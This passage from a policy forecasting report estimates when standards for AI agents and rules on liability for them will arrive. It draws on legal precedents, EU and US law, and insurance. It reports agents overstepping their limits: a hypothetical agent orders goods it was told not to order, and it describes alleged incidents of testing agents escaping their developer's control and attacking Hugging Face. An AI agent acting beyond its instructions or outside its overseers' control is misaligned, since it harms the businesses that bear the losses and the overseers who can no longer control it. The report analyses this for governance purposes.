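An early standard may freeze immature practice, and NIST's history with passwords supports this concern. In the early 2000s, it encouraged organisations to require special characters and regular password changes, and people responded by choosing predictable passwords and changing one digit each time. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but many organisations kept the old rules for years. The agencies behind the rogue-agent practices seem aware of the risk, since they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details.

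The opposite worry is that a protocol will become the standard by default before anyone has secured it. The classic case is email, whose basic protocol dates from 1982 and didn't check who had sent a message. Engineers later added ways to verify senders, but Google and Yahoo didn't begin requiring them of bulk senders until February 2024, when forged email had already been a problem for decades.

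This may be happening again with agents, but faster. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, now a common way to connect agents to tools, in November 2024 without a standard method for checking an agent's permissions. Four months later, it added an optional one. NIST thinks early deployments are repeating "a familiar pattern" by putting features ahead of security.

The second worry seems more serious for identity, because a standards body can revise a document more easily than thousands of shops can rebuild their checkouts. The password example is still a good reason to keep early standards narrow. A standard could require every agent to have its own credential, carry the limits its user has set and lose access when the user withdraws permission, without specifying how. An auditor could test all three requirements without knowing which technology will be widely adopted.

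### The first testable standard

The stages allow a rough forecast of when a recognised body will issue the first testable agent standard. The fastest route is through an industry group. If FIDO's agent work began in earnest in mid-2026 and takes 27 months, as its first login standards did, certification would start in autumn 2028.

The IETF route is slower. If a working group adopts a draft in mid-2027 and takes 41 months to finish it, the standard would become final near the end of 2030. A conformity test would take another 14 months, until early 2032.

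The median forecast is mid-2029, nine months after the fast route finishes. It is closer to the fast route's date than the slow route's because only one route has to succeed. The nine months allow for the fact that FIDO's first standards are a single, fairly favourable case, and that agents' authority is harder to specify than a login. The 80% range runs from the end of 2027 to early 2033. Its upper end is a year after the slow route finishes, to allow for the difficulty of testing machine-speed limits.

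### The first required standard

The base rate gives a later date for the first standard that a major buyer or regulator requires. The median for recent technologies is 12 years, and multiplying it by 0.8 to account for faster adoption gives 9.6 years.

The earlier spread, σ = 0.47, covers only differences between past cases. The median itself is also uncertain, by about 0.24 on the logarithmic scale if the seven cases are worth four independent ones. Treating the multiplier's range of 0.5 to 1.0 as an 80% range adds another 0.27. Together they give

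σ = √(0.47² + 0.24² + 0.27²) = 0.59

The forecast also includes a 5% chance that nobody ever requires a public standard. Smartphones may never face such a requirement, and histories of regulation probably omit other technologies that never did.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Base rate from first release | 12 years |
| Multiplied by 0.8 for faster adoption | 9.6 years |
| Median, counting from mid-2024 | Early 2034 |
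| Median after ruling out the time already passed and adding the 5% chance | Mid-2034 |
| 80% range | Spring 2029 to late 2049 |
| Range with one year added for machine speed | Spring 2029 to late 2050 |

The stages suggest an earlier date. The gaps between publication and requirement for card security and connected devices have a midpoint of 2.2 years. Adding that to mid-2029 gives autumn 2031. This estimate is probably too early because it assumes somebody will require the first testable standard, but buyers may ignore it and wait for a better one.

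Giving the two methods equal weight puts the median in early 2033. The range stays at spring 2029 to late 2050 because the stage estimate relies on too few cases to narrow it. Companies also take time to comply after a standard is required. The card industry's standard took three years to cover about half of spending, and a similar delay would put broad coverage of agents in about 2036.

A US regulator seems unlikely to be the first to require standards for agents. When the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). American bank regulators had already left agents out of their April guidance on managing model risk, as Joshi and colleagues note, although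 banks remain responsible for the agents they use. A card network or a government purchasing office is more likely to require standards first, because either can impose conditions on its customers or suppliers without a new law.

The forecast covers the US, the UK, the EU and the card networks, because most of the precedents come from them. China could move sooner. It published a draft standard for labelling AI-generated content in September 2024 and made the final version compulsory a year later.

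Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026) is more optimistic and predicts an "inflection" in agent identity between 2026 and 2028. The prediction may prove right for products, since large software companies already sell identity systems for agents. But there is no clear test for whether an inflection has happened, and companies could buy many of these systems years before anyone requires the systems to meet a common standard.

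### Two questions for 2028 and 2031

**By 31 December 2028, will a recognised body have published a final standard specifically for AI agents, with a public conformity test?** NIST, ISO, the IETF, the European standards bodies, the OpenID Foundation and the FIDO Alliance count as recognised bodies. The standard must set requirements for identifying agents, limiting their authority, recording their actions or stopping them. A protocol that only connects agents to tools doesn't count. The forecast probability is 35%.

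**By 31 December 2031, will the US federal government, the UK, the EU, Visa or Mastercard require companies to meet such a standard?** The requirement must be in force and apply to a whole class of suppliers, merchants or users. A standard doesn't count if it is only an optional way to comply with a law. The forecast is 40%, between the base rate's 31% and the slightly better than even chance suggested by the stages.

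## Forecasting when liability for agents will be settled and enforced

The liability milestone, a rule under which someone has paid, combines two events that could be years apart. A court or regulator may make one company pay for an agent's mistake under existing law. Other companies may wait much longer for a statute or appeal ruling that makes clear who would pay in their own cases.

### A hotel's purchasing agent

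Suppose a hotel manager tells an agent to collect quotes for 200 custom chairs but not to order any. The agent orders them anyway, and a small workshop spends $20,000 on timber and labour before the manager notices. The hotel refuses the chairs and nobody else wants them. The workshop could try to recover its money from the manager, the hotel, the company that developed the agent or the supplier of the underlying model.

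Its best claim is a contract claim against the hotel. A model law from 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts formed by electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms. A federal statute from 2000 also requires the agent's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. The hotel would reply that it had forbidden the order.

Agency law helps the workshop only by analogy, because software isn't a legal person and so can't legally be an agent. A company that leads outsiders to believe someone has authority to act for it usually has to honour the deals that person makes. The hotel gave the software its account and payment details, and the workshop couldn't see the manager's instruction. The manager probably owes nothing personally because he or she was acting for the hotel, but a household shopper has no employer to pay instead.

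The workshop has no contract with the developer or the model supplier, so it would have to sue them for negligence. It would have to prove that they owed it a duty of care, that they were careless and that their carelessness caused the loss. Even then, courts in the US and England usually don't award damages for a purely financial loss to someone who has no contract with the defendant.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. It mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would matter if the agent had instead ordered an industrial-strength cleaner that burned a guest. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, an injured person hasn't needed a contract with the manufacturer. But American courts still haven't agreed on whether software is a product.

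| Defendant | Workshop's $20,000 | Guest's burns |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Unlikely to pay | Possible, but the hotel usually pays |
| Hotel | Likely, under contract | Likely, for not checking the cleaner |
| Agent developer | Unlikely, as the loss is purely financial | Possible, if the agent was defective |
| Model supplier | Unlikely, for the same reason | Possible, if the model was defective |

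The hotel could then try to recover its payment from the developer, but software licences often cap such claims. If the hotel pays $40 a month for the software and the cap is a year's fees, it can recover at most $480. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by its AI agent.

### Where the proof fails

The model may have misread the instruction, the developer may have left out a confirmation step, or the hotel may have given the agent too much access. Each explanation points to a different defendant, who holds different records. Running the agent again may not show which explanation is right, since the same model can respond differently and the supplier may have replaced it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists both missing audit trails and harm with "no identifiable liable party" among the ways agents fail.

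Defendants can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) replies that the law asks whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. Published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions therefore weaken this defence. The reply is convincing for unwanted orders placed by agents, which users have reported since at least February 2025, but less convincing for new kinds of harm.

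Courts may never rule on these arguments when losses are small. Suppose the workshop has a 60% chance each of proving that the agent was defective, proving that the defect caused the order, and persuading the court to award damages for a financial loss. If the three are independent, its chance of winning against the developer is 0.6³, or 22%, and the claim is worth about $4,300 on average. An expert witness could cost more than that. The workshop would sue the hotel instead, and no court would decide whether the developer was responsible.

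### European law

The EU's AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, citing late technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from most of the duties until their design changes significantly, so a company that sells a hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid most of them for some time.

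The Act does little for the workshop in any case, since it gives victims no right to compensation. The same regulation lets the Commission's AI Office fine the operators of certain AI systems, but the fines go into the EU's general budget. The office has five years from an infringement to act, so it could fine a company as late as 2031 for something the company did in late 2026.

The main change in who pays victims comes from the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats developers of software, including AI, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because the directive covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount. EUbusiness notes that if proving a defect or its effect is excessively difficult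 for a claimant, a court may accept proof that it was likely.

All of this would help the burned guest but not the workshop. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons, which excludes companies. ActuIA notes that the directive doesn't cover lost money either, although a business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even when it isn't at fault.

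Member states are also passing their national laws at different speeds. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts and 12 without. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) gives 8 October as the scheduled date of the German parliament's vote. A press notice, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that the bill passed that week. Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a company.

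The new rules also apply only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. In most countries, manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude that defence. It seems likely to come up often in cases about agents, because developers can't predict everything their agents will do.

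The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped the workshop. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and to link a company's fault to what its AI did. It would have applied to any loss that national law recognised, including a company's. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

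### American law

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. If the workshop sued in California, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own, but it could blame the hotel's settings. Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024 that stops companies from blaming generative AI for breaches of consumer law.

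Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. One Senate bill from 2025 would have treated AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. Another would have protected developers from some lawsuits over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers disclosed how their systems worked. Neither approach has produced a federal rule on who pays for an agent's mistakes.

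Congress could also override state rules. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General, 2025) describes a letter from 36 state attorneys general opposing a plan to do so through a defence bill. Congress left the plan out of the bill, but in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such a challenge could remove a state rule just as companies and insurers start to rely on it.

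### What courts have decided about automated tools

Blycha and colleagues cite two cases that courts could extend to AI agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American judge let a rejected job applicant proceed with a claim that Workday, which supplies screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. The judge didn't decide whether Workday was liable. If other courts accept the argument, contracts with customers will protect software suppliers less.

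The closest precedent for a purchasing agent comes from Singapore. In 2017, a fault on the Quoine trading platform led its software to exchange cryptocurrency with a customer's program at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that the contracts were binding. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the court looked at what the customer's programmer knew when writing the program. That test suits software that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer doesn't choose each response.

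A Florida jury's 2025 verdict against Tesla shows how a court can divide responsibility. The jury found the driver mostly at fault for a fatal crash but held Tesla 33% responsible because of its Autopilot software. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, which included about $43 million as its share of the $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

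### Enforcement under way

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and states that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

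Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the penalties would total only $400,000. They would be far higher if the court counted every misled customer, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. It is unclear whether the state can use California's new limit on defendants blaming an AI's autonomy, since the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff.

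| Case | Harm | First filing | Decision | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | November 2022 | 2023 | February 2024, after 15 months | C$812 ordered |
| Quoine's trading platform | April 2017 | 2017 | February 2020, after 34 months | Damages left for later |
| Tesla's Autopilot | April 2019 | 2021 | August 2025, after just over 6 years | $243 million awarded, then contested |
| OpenAI's agents | July 2026 | November 2026, after 130 days | None | None |

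The California case reached a filing quickly. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) shows that investigators demanded documents within three months of the attack. But a contested trial and appeal could take years, and any penalties would go to public bodies, so Hugging Face would probably have to sue separately to recover its costs.

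The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry in summer 2026. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency is looking for possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on deceptive practices, so the inquiry may end with an order to change behaviour but no payment.

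Stanciuc reports that the European Commission was already looking into both companies in October. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month, about five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

An earlier case against OpenAI could help people harmed by agents, although it concerns a chatbot. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the suit on 1 June. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the claims include negligence and strict liability. If a court accepts that ChatGPT can be a defective product, it will be easier to argue that an agent can be too.

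### What insurers need to know

Insurance affects whether a victim gets paid, since a small developer may not have enough money to cover a large judgment. Some insurers have sought to exclude AI-related losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to do so in some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Such an exclusion could leave a business to pay for injuries caused by its AI agent.

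Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 the company Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays if an AI tool performs much worse than it did in initial tests. For example, it might pay for losses after a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A drop in accuracy is easier to measure than whether an agent respected its user's wishes, but the policy wouldn't cover an agent that had always made the same mistake.

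To price a policy, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses, how large the losses are and who will have to pay for them. Agents have a short record. If an insurer follows 300 agents for a year and sees no losses, it can rule out only annual loss rates above about 1%, because at that rate it would still have a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none.

The insurer also needs to know how many losses could happen at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $200,000. Claims will average $20 million a year and, if the losses are independent, will usually fall between $17 million and $23 million. Now suppose the losses instead come from a fault in one shared model, which occurs once in a hundred years and hits all 10,000 companies together. The average is the same, but the insurer owes $2 billion when the fault occurs. Since most agents rely on three families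 of models, an insurer can't safely assume that losses are independent.

Boiler insurers sent inspectors to reduce their losses, and insurers of AI agents could require access limits and protected logs. Those logs would also help courts establish what went wrong. But insurers often settle claims privately, which gets victims paid sooner and gives courts fewer chances to set precedents.

### Whether existing law is enough

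The argument for relying on existing law is strongest for claims against the company that deploys an agent. The Air Canada tribunal rejected the airline's excuse without needing an AI statute, and ordinary contract law gives the workshop a good claim against the hotel. Courts can also adapt as agents change, whereas a detailed statute might assign losses based on a design that developers soon abandon. Rinehart's argument for waiting therefore applies well to these claims.

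Existing law is much weaker further up the AI supply chain. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Benifei wants a renewed European approach to liability. Stanciuc reports that some politicians also want liability to cover testing and development. The new product rules cover only products that someone has put on the market or into service, which leaves a gap for experimental agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

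Blycha and colleagues go further and propose registering each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it, and having software check the agent's legal authority before it acts. They warn that strict liability without such a system could deter companies from using agents, because the companies couldn't manage or insure the risk. The workshop already knows that the hotel placed the order, so it doesn't need registration to identify the hotel. Registration also wouldn't show whether the hotel, the developer or the model supplier caused the mistake.

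A narrower rule would fix more of the problem by requiring companies to keep an agent's records for a set period and having courts presume fault when they don't. Victims could then prove more of their claims without a new theory of responsibility. Existing law is probably enough to produce the first payment for an agent's mistake, but not to settle how companies share the cost.

### Forecasting the first payment

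The earlier base rate for liability mixed lasting rules with one-off penalties. A better comparison for forecasting a first payment is the time from release until someone first paid or had to absorb losses under a legal rule.

| Technology | First payment | Years from release |
|---|---|---|
| Online payments | Banks and merchants absorb card fraud under existing law | 0, counted as 1 |
| Smartphones | W3 Innovations penalty, 2011 | 4 |
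| Driverless cars | San Francisco parking fines for Waymo, 2024 | 4 |
| Drones | $1,100 settlement with the aviation regulator, 2015 | 5 |
| Connected devices | Vizio's $2.2 million settlement over television tracking, 2017 | 6 |
| Cloud computing | Capital One fine, 2020 | 14 |
| High-frequency trading | Knight Capital fine, 2013 | 15 |

The lognormal distribution has a median of 5.2 years and a σ of 0.84. The parking fines for driverless cars are a weak example, but leaving that example out raises the median only to 5.4 years. Leaving out online payments raises it to 6.8 years.

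Recent incidents suggest an earlier date. Path was fined 12 months after its address-book uploads were discovered, Knight Capital 14 months after its losses, and Capital One 17 months after its breach. The order against Air Canada came 15 months after its chatbot gave bad advice. If the contested Tesla case counts as unfinished, the median is 15 months, which would put a payment for the Hugging Face attack in October 2027. Most of these cases are well known because someone paid, so that date is probably too early for this attack. But there are many other agents, and a small claim like the one against Air Canada could finish sooner than California's lawsuit.

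### Forecasting a settled rule

A settled rule is a statute in force, or a ruling by a jurisdiction's highest court, that determines who pays when an agent causes a loss. It must apply to most deployments, and someone must have paid under it. The new European product liability rules don't qualify on their own because they exclude purely financial losses, which are probably the most common kind of harm from agents. A card-network rule could settle liability for agents that make purchases, but not for those that write code or handle records.

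The starting point is the earlier base rate of 14 years. Uncertainty about the median and the adoption multiplier raises its σ from 0.76 to 0.88. Both forecasts in the table use a 0.8 multiplier for faster adoption and make no adjustment for machine speed.

| Step | First payment | Settled rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate from first release | 5.2 years | 14 years |
| Multiplied by 0.8 for faster adoption | 4.1 years | 11.2 years |
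| Median, counting from mid-2024 | August 2028 | Autumn 2035 |
| Median after ruling out the time already passed | Start of 2030 | Spring 2036 |
| Estimate from recent cases or procedures | October 2027 | Spring 2033 |
| Median, weighting both methods equally | End of 2028 | Late 2034 |
| 80% range | Mid-2027 to autumn 2038 | Autumn 2028 to 2059 |

The procedural estimate of when a rule will be settled assumes that the European Commission will propose a new liability law at the end of 2027, which it hasn't promised to do. The product liability directive took 50 months from its proposal to the deadline for countries to adopt it into national law. At the same pace, a new law would take effect in early 2032, and a first payment 15 months later would come in spring 2033. American courts seem unlikely to be much faster, since the Tesla case took six years to reach a verdict.

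The range for a settled rule is wide because the base rate includes both steamboats and smartphones. The late end is plausible because other states took decades to follow New York after *MacPherson*. Private settlements and low liability caps in licences could keep agent cases out of the higher courts for just as long. The forecast for a first payment assumes that nobody has already made one that went unnoticed.

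### Two questions for 2028 and 2032

**By 31 December 2028, will someone have paid a judgment or penalty because of an AI agent's action?** A court, tribunal or regulator in the US, Canada, the UK or the EU must have ordered or approved the payment. The published decision must identify the agent's action as a cause of the harm. Private settlements, chatbot statements and accidents involving driverless cars don't count. A penalty against OpenAI for the attack would count, but one for misleading statements alone would not. The forecast is 45%, slightly below even because some decisions and payments may never become public.

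**By 31 December 2032, will the EU, the UK, the US federal government or California have a settled rule on purely financial losses that agents cause to third parties?** The rule must state how to divide responsibility between the company that deploys an agent and the company that develops it, and at least one published payment must have followed from it. The forecast is 30%, below the base rate of 35%, because even a European law proposed by the end of 2027 would probably lead to its first payment only after the deadline.
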